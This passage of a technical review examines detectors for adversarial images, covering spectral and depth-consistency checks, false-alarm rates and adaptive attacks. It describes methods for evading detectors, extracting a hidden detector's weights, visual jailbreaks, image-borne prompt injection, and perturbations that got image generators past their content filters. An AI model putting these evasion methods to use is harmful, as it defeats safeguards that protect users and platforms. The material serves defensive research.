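Another 39 features describe how brightness changes from pixel to pixel. FeatureLens uses Sobel filters, which estimate the horizontal change Gx and the vertical change Gy around each pixel, and computes

strength = √(Gx² + Gy²),  direction = arctan(Gy / Gx)

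It records the mean, standard deviation and entropy of these changes, plus a histogram of their directions with 36 bins. Two more features measure the density of edges and the average response to a set of texture filters. The last is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures how far an image lies from a reference set of normal images. For one image z and n reference images rᵢ, the standard formula is

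MMD² = k(z, z) − (2/n) Σ k(z, rᵢ) + (1/n²) Σ Σ k(rᵢ, rⱼ)

where k measures the similarity of two feature lists.

Yang and colleagues feed the 51 numbers to one of three small classifiers: a support vector machine (SVM), a neural network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, or XGBoost, which combines 100 shallow decision trees. They test four attacks, FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and DAmageNet (a ready-made collection of adversarial images based on ImageNet), and use 3,000 clean and 3,000 attacked images for each.

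When training and test attacks matched, XGBoost was 99.5% to 99.9% accurate on all four. The next table shows results for attacks that the classifiers were not trained on. Each entry gives accuracy, then AUC, in per cent.

| Trained on | Tested on | SVM | Neural network | XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlini-Wagner | PGD | 98.4 / 98.7 | 99.3 / 99.9 | 99.4 / 99.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner | DAmageNet | 88.8 / 98.0 | 86.2 / 99.2 | 89.8 / 99.3 |
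| PGD | Carlini-Wagner | 98.0 / 98.7 | 95.8 / 99.4 | 91.6 / 99.8 |
| PGD | DAmageNet | 97.0 / 98.4 | 90.4 / 99.6 | 91.9 / 99.7 |

The AUC hardly falls, but accuracy drops by as much as 13 percentage points, so the detector's ranking of images carries over to new attacks much better than its threshold does. On a balanced test set, an accuracy of 86.2% means the miss rate and the false positive rate add up to about 28%. If the clean images resembled those used in training, nearly all of these errors would be misses. An operator could recover much of the lost accuracy by moving the threshold, but would need examples of the new attack to know that this was necessary.

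Two earlier detectors Yang and colleagues retested averaged only 83% to 86% accuracy on the same transfers. However, 4 of the 16 combinations they describe as transfers use a mixed test set that includes the training attack. They also state that they used DAmageNet only for testing, but they report results for detectors trained on it.

FeatureLens reached a surprisingly high 99.7% on Carlini-Wagner with a summary of the image that discards most of the information, whereas the earlier input-image detectors did little better than chance on this attack on large photographs. The attack may have run with settings that produced larger perturbations. The program that made the attacked images may also have resized them or saved them differently from the clean ones, in which case a detector could learn to recognise the processing. A simple control would be to run clean images through the same program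 with the perturbation set to zero and check that the detector still classifies them as clean.

The test on a new kind of attack adds to this doubt. Visual jailbreaks are perturbed images that make a vision-language model comply with requests it should refuse. FeatureLens was 86.8% accurate on them at a budget of 16/255, 92.4% at 32/255, 94.8% at 64/255 and 98.2% with no limit. At 16/255, which is twice the customary budget, it did worse than on Carlini-Wagner, a minimal-norm attack. It is unclear how new the attack was to the detector, since Yang and colleagues mention a pre-trained detector but also split the jailbreak images into training and test sets.

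Their proof that clean and attacked images are linearly separable only separates each clean image from its own attacked copy. For a clean image with features φ(x) and an attacked copy with features φ(x′), the proof sets w = φ(x′) − φ(x) and places the boundary halfway between them. This works for any two different points, but it gives each pair its own boundary, and a detector needs one boundary for all images.

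### Changes in clean images

Ordinary processing alters the spectrum in ways that a detector can misclassify as an attack. JPEG compression applies the DCT to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds each coefficient to a multiple of a step size. With a step of 16, if a coefficient doesn't round to zero, its rounding error is typically 16/√12, or 4.6 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is larger than many adversarial perturbations. Many high-frequency coefficients round to zero, which removes detail, and the edges between blocks add a regular pattern.

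Blur and enlargement reduce fine detail. Averaging each pixel with its left and right neighbours multiplies the strength of a horizontal wave of r cycles across N pixels by

(1 + 2 cos(2πr/N)) / 3

which leaves the finest wave with one ninth of its power. Enlarging a photograph from 112 to 224 pixels leaves little power beyond the frequencies that the smaller version could hold. Sensor noise has the opposite effect. In the earlier example of an idealised photograph, the perturbation was itself independent noise, so grain of the same strength from a cheap camera would produce the same average spectrum. A detector trained to look for extra fine detail would flag the grainy photograph and might pass an attacked one after blurring, while a detector that flags any unusual spectrum might flag both.

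*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* measured the effect of compression on a detector for perturbed face images. The detector crops each image in three ways and records how the answers of eight fake-image recognisers change. In a pilot test it had an AUC of 98.1% and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of unperturbed fakes. On the competition's test images, where the team estimated the JPEG quality from visible block edges, the false positive rate was far higher:

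| Estimated JPEG quality | Images | Wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 or more | 2,445 | 6.7% |
| 80 to 89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 70 to 79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 60 to 69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 50 to 59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |

Over all 6,002 images, that comes to about 27%. In a check on twenty real images, JPEG compression had an effect more like that of an attack than noise, blur or rotation did.

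The team's next detector measured Mahalanobis distances in several layers of a network. It separated attacked images perfectly in a pilot with 100 images of each kind, but at full scale it caught none of the team's own 1,002 attacked images. After the team refitted the reference statistics on the larger and more varied collection, typical distances were nearly seven times as large, and the old decision boundary was no longer valid. Changing the threshold could not fix a simpler version of the detector. On one network, its AUC for telling attacked images from clean ones compressed at quality 60 was 2%, because it nearly always rated the compressed images as more suspicious than the attacked ones.

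Spectral methods for recognising AI-generated faces have a similar weakness to this non-spectral detector. *Frequency Bias Matters* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that recognisers trained on images from one generator did poorly on images from another, and on compressed or noisy images. Removing high frequencies from the training and test images lowered accuracy on the original generator but improved it on the unfamiliar images for two of the four networks. In a separate experiment, accuracy on unfamiliar images rose early in training, then fell as the network fitted fine detail more closely.

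Some detectors tolerate noise better. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports 96.4% accuracy on CIFAR images with ordinary Gaussian noise, and its precision and recall imply a false positive rate of about 3%. That result does not cover JPEG compression or blur. Detectors that rely on how a model reacts to processing can also perform poorly. *Detecting and Correcting Adversarial Images Using Image Processing Operations* (2019) found that even a small blur changed the labels of many clean images.

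A new camera can change noise, sharpening and compression at once. The tests across datasets are the closest substitute for a test across cameras, and they suggest that an operator should remeasure the false positive rate whenever the source of the images changes. Resetting the threshold on local clean images restores the intended false positive rate, but if those images look more like attacked ones than the earlier clean images did, the detector will catch fewer attacks.

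### False alarms when attacks are rare

Attacks may be much rarer than the one image in a thousand assumed in the earlier example. Suppose a service receives a million images, of which 100 are attacked, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 95 attacked images and raises 0.05 × 999,900 = 49,995 false alarms. In general, if a share π of images is attacked, the share of flags that are correct is

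π · TPR / ( π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR )

which here is 0.19%, or about one flag in 527. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the service would get about 1,000 false alarms. If the detector still caught 95 attacks, about one flag in 12 would be correct.

A detector that catches 95% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate would probably catch fewer at a stricter threshold. If the scores of clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, this detector has an AUC of 99%, but lowering its false positive rate to 0.1% cuts its true positive rate to 58%. A detector can therefore have an excellent AUC and still be of little use when attacks are rare. *ML-LOO* reports true positive rates at several low false positive rates, which are much more informative for an operator than AUC.

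The input-image detector that Lorenz and colleagues tested on ImageNet had an implied false positive rate of about 29%, which would mean roughly 290,000 false alarms per million images.

### What a small test can establish

A false positive rate as low as 0.1% is also hard to verify. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent clean images is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

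p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no false alarms in 500 clean images, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 0.6%, or 6,000 false alarms per million clean images. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean images with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. If there is one false alarm, showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 4,700 images.

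Most of the tests described here are too small to establish a very low false-alarm rate. *NeuroTrace* used 200 clean test items per attack, so even if it had raised no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. By the same calculation, Lorenz and colleagues' 100% detection rate on CIFAR-10, which is based on about 300 perturbed images, leaves room for a true miss rate as high as 1%.

The formula assumes that the images are independent and come from the same source as future ones. A thousand consecutive frames from one car journey provide much less evidence than a thousand unrelated photographs, and tests on clean studio portraits, however many, cannot bound the false positive rate on compressed holiday pictures.

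### What a calibration report should state

A report on a detector's calibration should give enough detail for an operator to work out how many false alarms and missed attacks to expect:

- The source and number of the clean images, with their sizes, file formats and cameras, and whether they include images that the model misclassifies.
- Every attack used to train the detector, set its threshold or choose between designs, with the budget, settings and target model. The attacks kept back for testing belong in a separate list.
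- The threshold, fixed before the final test, and the true and false positive rates at that threshold for each attack and budget. An average over attacks can hide one that the detector always misses.
- The number of test images behind each rate and a 95% confidence limit, with related images, such as frames from one video, counted as a group.
- The false positive rate after JPEG compression at several qualities, resizing, blur and noise, and on at least one camera or dataset that played no part in the calibration.
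- The expected number of false alarms per million images, the share of flags likely to be correct at a realistic rate of attack, and the changes in the incoming images that would require a new calibration.

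## Whether a depth check withstands an attacker who knows of it

An attacker who knows about a depth check can add evading it to the attack's objective, as Carlini and Wagner did with other detectors. Defenders reply that this is harder when a network has several outputs, because a single perturbation has to produce the result the attacker wants in all of them.

### The argument from several outputs

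Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, put this argument in mathematical form. Take a network with M outputs, each with its own loss, and an attacker who wants to raise the average of the M losses. Let rᵢ be the gradient of loss i with respect to the image. For a small perturbation of fixed L2 size, the most the attacker can gain is proportional to the length of the average gradient, (r₁ + … + r_M)/M. Gradients that point in unrelated directions partly cancel. If they all have zero mean and the same spread, the length is proportional to

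√( (1 + (2/M) · Σ ρᵢⱼ) / M )

where the sum runs over all pairs of tasks and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between their gradients. For unrelated tasks this falls as 1/√M. For two tasks it is √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.71 if ρ = 0 and 0.87 if ρ = 0.5.

A depth check adds only one or two terms to the attacker's objective, so the gain is limited. If two tasks have unrelated gradients of equal length, the attacker needs a perturbation about 1.4 times as large to damage both as much as it could damage either one alone. A third term for the detector raises this to about 1.7 times, or roughly 14/255 instead of 8/255.

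The theorem also assumes that the attacker wants to damage every output. An attacker evading a depth check may prefer to leave the depth map unchanged, which is easier when the gradients are unrelated. If the segmentation gradient r₁ and the depth gradient r₂ are orthogonal, a small step along r₁ damages the segmentation as much as it would if the attacker ignored depth, and leaves the depth loss unchanged.

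Training on extra tasks helped a little in experiments by Mao and colleagues, who attacked networks on Cityscapes street images with 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. Segmentation mIoU, the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over classes, fell from 48.6% to 10.2% for a network trained on segmentation alone, and to about 11% with extra tasks. The depth error rose from 1.8 to 10.8 for a network trained only on depth, and to 9.7 for one that also learned segmentation. When the researchers added tasks one by one on indoor images, only depth made the joint gradient longer, which they attribute to the wide range of depth values.

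*Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 935 networks. The benefit held for L2 attacks but not reliably for L∞ attacks, budgets above 4/255 or larger encoders. With the two largest ResNet encoders, 80% of the multi-task networks were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts to an attack on one task.

They also tested a defence that adjusts each task's weight in training. In a network trained on depth and segmentation, PGD raised the depth error by 5.7 times its clean value with equal weights and by 1.25 times with tuned weights. Auto-PGD, which chooses its own step sizes, raised it by 17.2 and 18.3 times respectively. Tuning had seemed to protect the network only because plain PGD was a weak attack. Well-chosen extra tasks may still be useful alongside adversarial training, as *GAT* (2023) reports.

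### A shared encoder as a single target

If the segmentation and depth decoders read the same features, an attacker who controls those features controls both outputs. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, trained networks to predict segmentation, depth and surface direction, with anything from none to all of the encoder layers shared. When the networks were separate, attacking only the segmentation did 2% as much relative damage to the other two tasks as to segmentation, and this rose to 46% with a fully shared encoder. Sharing therefore makes an attacker who doesn't know of the depth check disturb the depth map by accident, and the crowd-counting detector relies on that disturbance.

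An informed attacker can go after all the tasks together. The obvious method is to add up their losses, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that the task with the largest gradient then dominates, in their case segmentation. They divide each gradient by the current value of its loss:

step direction = sign( Σ ∇Lᵢ / Lᵢ )

On the fully shared network, with a budget of 8/255 and the Auto-PGD version of the attack, simple addition worsened the three tasks by 67% on average, and the balanced version worsened them by 109%. The figure can exceed 100% because an error can more than double. The balanced attack worsened three separate networks by 88%, so separate networks are only a little harder to damage together if the attacker has the weights of all of them.

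Attackers can also damage one task and spare the rest. *Stealthy Multi-Task Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an attack on segmentation that preserves the performance of the other tasks. Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning*, even damage a task whose output the attacker never sees. They retrain a copy B′ of the shared backbone B on the visible tasks, so that it forgets the hidden one, and then look for a perturbation η that makes the original imitate the copy:

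minimise ‖B(x + η) − B′(x)‖

The attack damaged the hidden task much more than earlier attacks that lacked access to it, and it did little damage to the visible tasks. Zhe and colleagues worked with photographs of faces and clothing, not with depth. Still, the two methods show that attackers can change shared features in ways that affect one decoder and barely affect another. An attack that left the depth map intact would pass the crowd-counting detector, which flags only errors in depth. The edge-consistency detector is harder to evade, because the false segmentation must also have plausible edges.

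### Adaptive tests of the edge-consistency detector

Klingner and colleagues attacked their own detector in two ways. The first extends FGSM and PGD with a joint objective, which the attacker maximises:

J = J(depth) + J(segmentation) − μ · J(consistency)

The first two terms are the network's training losses. J(consistency) is low when the edges of the image, the depth map and the segmentation agree, so subtracting it rewards agreement. The second attack is orthogonal projected gradient descent, which had recently defeated four other detectors.

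The table gives the percentage of perturbed images the detector flagged at a 5% false positive rate, first on KITTI and then on Cityscapes. All rows except the last use PGD.

| Attack aimed at | Strength 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segmentation | 6 / 10 | 5 / 37 | 31 / 85 | 71 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 91 / 99 |
| Depth | 5 / 6 | 5 / 23 | 16 / 75 | 64 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
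| Both | 6 / 9 | 6 / 39 | 26 / 84 | 74 / 100 | 98 / 100 | 93 / 99 |
| Both, and consistency with μ = 0.01 | 5 / 9 | 7 / 36 | 28 / 85 | 76 / 99 | 99 / 100 | 93 / 99 |
| Both, and consistency with μ = 1 | 5 / 11 | 8 / 38 | 28 / 83 | 77 / 99 | 96 / 100 | 94 / 100 |
| Orthogonal attack | 6 / 11 | 9 / 37 | 26 / 89 | 62 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Detection rates are hard to interpret without knowing how much damage the attacks did, and Klingner and colleagues show that only in a graph for KITTI. On clean images, their network's mIoU was 51.6%, and 89.4% of its depth values were within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. Both measures fall as the perturbation grows. Mao and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much. At 4/255, their networks lost nearly four fifths of their segmentation accuracy and made depth errors five to six times as large. If Klingner and colleagues' network suffers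 similarly, an informed attacker at strength 4 could do that much damage and evade the detector on about 70% of KITTI images, but on only 11% to 17% of Cityscapes images.

Klingner and colleagues conclude that their method "cannot be fooled even if the attacker has white box knowledge". They suggest that damaging the outputs conflicts with keeping their edges consistent, and cite Mao and colleagues' theorem in support.

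### Whether the tests were strong enough

The results look more as if the consistency term had no effect on the attack. Adding the term changed no detection rate by more than three percentage points, and neither did increasing its weight a hundredfold. With 200 KITTI images, chance alone could produce differences of that size. The theorem cannot explain this either, because it predicts that each extra goal weakens an attack somewhat, not that the goal has no effect.

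With a large enough μ, the attack would ignore damage and only make the edges agree. Detection should then fall, since an unaltered image already passes 95% of the time. The defender needs to know how much damage the attack still does when detection starts to fall. The two values of μ tested don't show this, because both were apparently too small to have an effect.

One likely cause is the imbalance that Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe. The consistency loss stays close to 1 or below, while the segmentation loss has no upper limit. PGD uses only the sign of the summed gradient, so if the consistency loss has a much smaller gradient, it changes whether PGD raises or lowers the value of only a few pixels. The attack on both tasks gave almost the same detection rates as the attack on segmentation alone, which suggests that segmentation dominated here too.

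Another cause may be the substitute that the attack used for the detector's segmentation edges. Those edges depend only on each pixel's most likely class, which gives no useful gradient, so the attack used differences between class probabilities. Suppose there are only two classes, road and pavement, and consider two pairs of neighbouring pixels:

| Probability of road, first pixel | Second pixel | Edge in the substitute | Edge in the detector |
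| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0 |

In both rows, the substitute would lead an attacker in the wrong direction. An attacker could reduce it steadily and still leave the segmentation full of speckles that the detector counts as edges. The substitute also compares patches of 3 by 3 pixels, whereas the detector uses the original form of structural similarity.

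Neither problem is hard to fix. Attackers can sharpen the probabilities by dividing the network's raw scores by a small number T before converting them:

pₛ = exp(Zₛ/T) / Σ exp(Zⱼ/T)

With T = 0.01, the edges in the table become 0.96 and almost exactly 0. Alternatively, the attacker can use the smooth version only to compute the gradient, which is the standard workaround that Tramèr and colleagues describe. The attacker could also exploit the two-of-three vote by getting only two scores to pass and no longer improving them once they do. The published objective keeps optimizing the average of all three.

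The orthogonal attack also has problems. At strength 8 on KITTI, it evaded the detector more often than plain PGD did, with 62% of its images flagged compared with 71%. But at strength 32, the detector caught all of its images and only 91% of those from PGD aimed at segmentation. The tests of RADAR showed the same warning sign. Klingner and colleagues say that the orthogonal attack "implicitly" optimises against their detector, but they don't specify what replaced the missing gradient.

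Klingner and colleagues' test only partly meets the standards set by Carlini and Wagner and later by Tramèr and colleagues. They used iterative attacks, fixed the false positive rate, wrote down a joint objective and released their code, which is more than many developers of detectors have done. They did not show that the attack optimised its own objective, or report results with several substitutes, random restarts or a gradient-free method. All the adaptive tests described here are the developers' own. The balanced attack of Zhang, Liu and colleagues would be an obvious one to try, but they ran it only on networks without a detector. The evidence supports only the claim that this detector withstands simple attempts to add its loss to PGD.

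### Steering the depth estimate

An informed attacker also has better options than breaking up the outputs and then trying to repair their edges, such as choosing an error that leaves the edges in place.

*Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, by Wong, Cicek and Soatto, shows how precisely an attacker can choose the depth map. They picked a target map and ran 500 steps of gradient descent to bring the network's output towards it, which took about 12 seconds per image. On 200 KITTI scenes, with no pixel value changed by more than about 5/255, they made the whole scene appear 10% closer or farther, with an average error below 0.5%. They could also shift the scene by up to 30%, remove a car or a cyclist, or replace a busy street with an open road. Turning the depth map upside down was much harder, with an error of about 15%, probably because the network had learned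 that nearby things are at the bottom of the picture.

The edge-consistency test cannot register a uniform change of scale, because it divides the inverse depth by the image's average:

η(i) = (1/d(i)) / average(1/d)

If every distance d grows by 10%, the top and bottom of this fraction both shrink by the same factor, and η stays the same. The depth edges therefore do not change, but a car 20 metres away now appears to be 22 metres away. The perturbation might still reveal the attack by disturbing the image edges or the segmentation, as Gaussian noise does. The attacker could add terms to limit these side effects, but Klingner and colleagues did not test such an attack.

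Wong and colleagues also found that perturbing only a person's surroundings can be enough to remove the person from the depth map, because the network uses the rest of the scene as context. If the edge test is run on separate patches, as proposed, the patch with the error may therefore contain no perturbation. The group was also able to rescale and flip the output of VNL, the depth estimator that Liu, Salzmann and Fua used in place of a sensor in their crowd-counting experiment. An attacker with access to both networks could try to move the reference depth along with the estimate.

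A defence for depth networks has already failed against an attacker who knew of it. *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks*, by Hu and Okatani, uses a second network to mask the pixels that matter least. At ε = 0.05, an attack on the depth network alone raised its error from 0.56 to 1.06 without the mask. With a mask computed from the attacked image, the same attack raised the error from 0.68 to only 0.81. When Hu and Okatani attacked both networks together, the error reached 1.05, almost as high as with no defence. They then trained the masking network on attacked images, but considered only attackers unaware of the mask.

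### Separate networks and shared backbones

When a depth check uses a separate depth estimator, the attacker must fool two networks with different weights. *BiTAA* (Zhang, Zhou and Yin, 2025) shows that a single change can fool both. The attack alters a three-dimensional model of a car so that pictures of it from several angles mislead an object detector and a separate depth estimator. The detector's average precision fell from 74.7% to 15.0%. The average depth error, as a fraction of the true distance, rose only from 0.188 to 0.199, but the attackers could choose the direction and size of the shift. When they tried to make the car appear about 10% nearer or farther, its estimated depth shifted by very nearly that much.

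A check that looks for badly damaged depth would have difficulty detecting such a small, deliberate bias. However, the changes to the car's shape and colour are visible, so this is not the kind of adversarial perturbation that limits how much each pixel can change. It is evidence that the two goals are compatible, but it gives little indication of how large a hidden perturbation would have to be.

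Two networks may also be less separate than they appear. Many developers now start from a vision foundation model, a large network trained on broad data that serves as the backbone for many tasks. A segmentation system and an off-the-shelf depth estimator from different suppliers may both use the same one. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attack such a backbone f without knowing what it will be used for. If μ is its average output over a set of ordinary images, the attack runs PGD to

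minimise cosine similarity( f(x′) − μ, f(x) − μ )

so that the features point as far away from the original ones as the budget allows. Pulfer and colleagues report that the same perturbed images cause errors in several tasks, including classification and segmentation, with a typical change of about 2.5/255. An attack designed for one task did more harm to that task but carried over poorly to others.

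*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) describes an attack that degrades depth estimation by disturbing the backbone's final features and its attention, which determines how much each part of the image influences the others. Disturbing the attention degraded depth estimation and segmentation more than disturbing the final features did. At a perturbation size of 2/255 and without labels, the attack also changed the classification of at least 97% of images on three networks.

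An attack that scrambles every output may be easy for a consistency check to notice. A targeted version is more worrying. Suppose the attacker finds a perturbation that makes the backbone's features match those of a different clean photograph, x₂:

f(x′) ≈ f(x₂)

Every decoder that uses only those features would then describe the scene in x₂. The depth map and the labels would be wrong but consistent with each other, so only a comparison with the image itself, or with something outside the backbone, could reveal the error. Two of the three edge scores involve such a comparison, which gives that design an advantage over a check that compares only depth and labels. A developer who adds a depth estimator as an independent check should therefore find out which backbone each network uses and whether its weights are public.

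A depth sensor constrains an informed attacker more than estimated depth does, because the attacker has no gradient to use for changing the sensor's reading. The attacker has to choose errors that fit the true geometry, such as labelling a truck as a bus. Making the truck disappear would contradict the sensor's reading, however well the attacker knew the detector.

### Combining spectral and depth checks

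Spectral and depth checks detect different things, so it makes sense to run both and flag an image that fails either one. Developers have tested the checks described above only separately, so the value of combining them still has to be estimated.

If the spectral check misses a share m₁ of attacks and the depth check a share m₂, the combination misses m₁m₂ when the misses are independent. With 40% and 30%, that would be 12%. But if the spectral check also misses every attack that the depth check misses, the combination misses 30%, no fewer than the depth check alone. Two checks that each wrongly flag 5% of clean images could together flag up to 10%. To keep the total at 5%, both would need thresholds that flag fewer images, and each would then catch fewer attacks.

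The misses are unlikely to be independent, because both checks have trouble with small perturbations. Suppose half of all attacks are faint and each check misses 80% of them, while each misses only 5% of the strong ones. Each check then misses 42.5% overall. Independence would suggest that both miss 18%, but the true figure is

½ · 0.8² + ½ · 0.05² ≈ 32%

even if the misses are independent within each group. The published results point in this direction, since the input-image spectral detector and the edge detector were both close to chance against the weakest perturbations. An attacker who stays at that level may pass both without knowing that either exists.

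Combining the spectral and depth checks looks more useful against larger perturbations from attackers who don't know about them. A smooth, low-frequency perturbation may evade a spectral detector and still break up the segmentation. Ordinary PGD that relabels a truck as a bus keeps the edges in place but may leave the usual spectral trace.

An attacker who knows about both checks can include them in one objective:

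minimise L(x′) + λ₁ · D(spectral) + λ₂ · D(depth)

The cost depends on how strongly the three goals conflict. For a small step, suppose the attacker removes from the model's gradient the parts that lie along the two detectors' gradients, and that these are at right angles to each other. If c₁ and c₂ are the cosines of the angles between the model's gradient and each of theirs, the remaining strength is

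√(1 − c₁² − c₂²)

If both cosines have a magnitude of 0.1, the attacker keeps 99% of the original strength. If both have a magnitude of 0.5, the attacker keeps 71%, and the perturbation has to be about 1.4 times as large to compensate. An image of 192 by 640 pixels, the size Klingner and colleagues used, has 368,640 values, so two unrelated gradients would be almost exactly at right angles. However, gradients that pass through the same encoder are related, and their cosines cannot be inferred from the detection rates of separate tests.

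*BiTAA* gives an indirect hint of how much an attack weakens when its changes must be smooth. Its objective includes a term that limits visible changes, with penalties for abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels and, optionally, for high-frequency energy. Removing the whole term lowered the object detector's precision only from 15.4% to 15.0%, so keeping the change smooth had weakened the attack very little. Zhang, Zhou and Yin did not test the attacked images on a spectral detector. A direct test would attack the model and both checks together, hold the combined false positive rate at 5%, and count the images that cause serious errors and pass both checks. Combining the checks would be worthwhile only if that count were clearly lower than for the better of the two checks alone at the same false positive rate.

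## Attackers with limited knowledge, and vision-language models

The adaptive attacks described so far mostly assume that the attacker has the detector's parameters. Defenders reply that few real attackers do. A company can run its detector on its own servers, keep it secret and never show users its scores. Someone who uploads an image perturbed with a downloaded program is then what Carlini and Wagner call a zero-knowledge attacker, and detection rates from ordinary tests are a fair guide to how well the detector will work. Spam filters are similarly useful even though a determined sender can get past them, because most spam comes from senders who don't try very hard.

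The argument is strongest when the attacker cannot see the model either. A perturbation transferred from another model usually needs to be larger than one computed with the target's own gradients, and spectral and depth checks both detect large perturbations best.

### Getting past a hidden detector

An attacker who can guess what kind of detector a company uses can build a substitute. For SpectralDefense, the features and the images and attacks used for training are all public. A logistic regression trained by the attacker would probably have similar weights to the company's, and an image that passes one would often pass the other.

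A detector that returns its score gives away much more. For logistic regression,

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w·s + b

so every score gives the attacker one linear equation in the unknown weights. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 magnitudes, but nearly half duplicate others, which leaves 1,542 distinct ones. About 1,543 suitable images and their exact scores would therefore reveal everything about the detector that affects its decisions. Operators should return only a yes or no, or preferably nothing.

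Repeated attempts can work without any copy of the detector. If each new variant of an attack has an independent chance p of succeeding undetected, the chance that at least one of n variants does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defence stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts and a 90% chance in 45. Zhang and colleagues make this argument in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, in which they attacked deployed models. They add that an attacker can first test variants in private, through a developer interface or a private account.

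The operator can make this harder by counting flags per account. With p = 5%, an attacker fails 19 times on average before the first success. If the detector causes those failures, it raises 19 flags, whereas at a 5% false positive rate an honest user gets about one flag in 20 uploads. The attacker can spread the attempts over many accounts, but can't use a model's developer interface to test a detector that only the platform runs.

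Keeping a detector secret is difficult in the long run. Researchers publish their code, as Carlini and Wagner ask them to, and a vendor may sell the same detector to hundreds of customers. Anyone who obtains a copy can attack it with full knowledge, without ever sending the vendor a suspicious image.

### Attacks on deployed models

Zhang and colleagues tested six models that were in commercial use in spring 2026, without access to their weights or knowledge of their architecture. They computed perturbations on public CLIP-type image encoders, which learn to match images with captions and serve as the visual front end of many vision-language models. The perturbation budget was mostly 8/255. The attack combined PGD with a 2016 technique for making perturbations transfer to other models. They used old methods to establish a lower bound on what attackers can do.

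In one test, they perturbed eight photographs of well-documented historical events and asked each model five times whether the picture was authentic. In another, they perturbed photographs of ten public figures so that the models would mistake each person for one of the other nine. They left GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 out of the second test because those models decline to identify people.

| Model | Real event called fake | Correct person not named | Attacker's chosen person named |
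| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 84.4% | 22.2% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 95.6% | 54.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 95.6% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 87.8% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |

Hiding a person's identity was much easier than replacing it with a chosen one. The attacks also worked on content filters. Three image generators refused every request to redraw a set of explicit pictures. After the pictures were perturbed, the generators accepted 70% to 100% of the requests, depending on the generator and the attack's target.

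These results support part of the defenders' argument, because the attackers needed fairly large perturbations. In the test with public figures, the attacker's chosen name almost never came up at 4/255, but it came up in 22% to 54% of cases at 8/255 and 56% to 78% at 16/255. By comparison, AutoAttack with full access to an undefended ImageNet classifier succeeds on 97% of images at 0.5/255, although it has the easier task of causing any error. Images with prominent text, such as medicine boxes, needed 32/255. Attentive viewers could notice some of the perturbations. When Zhang and colleagues showed three of the models an original and its perturbed copy and asked which had been manipulated, the models identified the perturbed copy, citing visible high-frequency noise.

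A spectral detector would therefore probably have a signal to measure, but Zhang and colleagues report no test of the attacks against a spectral detector or a depth check. If any of the companies screen uploads for perturbations, their screening did not stop these attacks. The perturbations also survive common forms of image degradation. A screenshot of a perturbed image still misled a reverse image search, so the attack does not depend entirely on the finest detail.

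Zhang and colleagues expect little from defences that try to make the models robust. They suggest getting models to describe what they see in more detail, which can expose a mismatch to the user. In one case, a model asked about a perturbed image of a box of a common painkiller went on to mention a different drug. They also suggest using cryptographic signatures that tie a photograph to the camera that took it.

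### DE-FIVE

*DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, June 2026) applies spectral detection to vision-language models. It considers visual jailbreaks, in which the user supplies the perturbed image, and indirect prompt injections, in which someone else hides an instruction in an image that an innocent user later gives the model. Its example is a photograph on a CV that makes the model recommend the candidate for interview.

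DE-FIVE combines a score from the image's Fourier spectrum with one from the model's image encoder. The spectral score uses two features. One is the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy, with the boundary at a radius of 8:

R = Σ |F|² outside the circle / Σ |F|² inside the circle

The other, H, is the spectrum's entropy, which FeatureLens also uses. H omits the usual minus sign, so it is always negative and moves towards zero as the magnitudes become more even. The spectral score is the average of R and H.

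A weakness of the energy ratio is that it changes with the image's average brightness, because the low-frequency circle includes F(0, 0), which depends on that brightness. If the idealised photograph from the earlier noise example has an average brightness of 0.5, its ratio is 0.113, and noise of 8/255 raises it to 0.117. Lowering the average brightness to 0.4 instead, with the same contrast, raises the ratio to 0.168, a change about fifteen times as large. This sensitivity to brightness may be why the ratio did poorly on its own.

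The paper is also inconsistent about which way the ratio should move. Zhong and colleagues expect attacks to weaken high frequencies, citing Lorenz and colleagues. But their combined formula treats a higher ratio as more suspicious, which fits the earlier evidence better.

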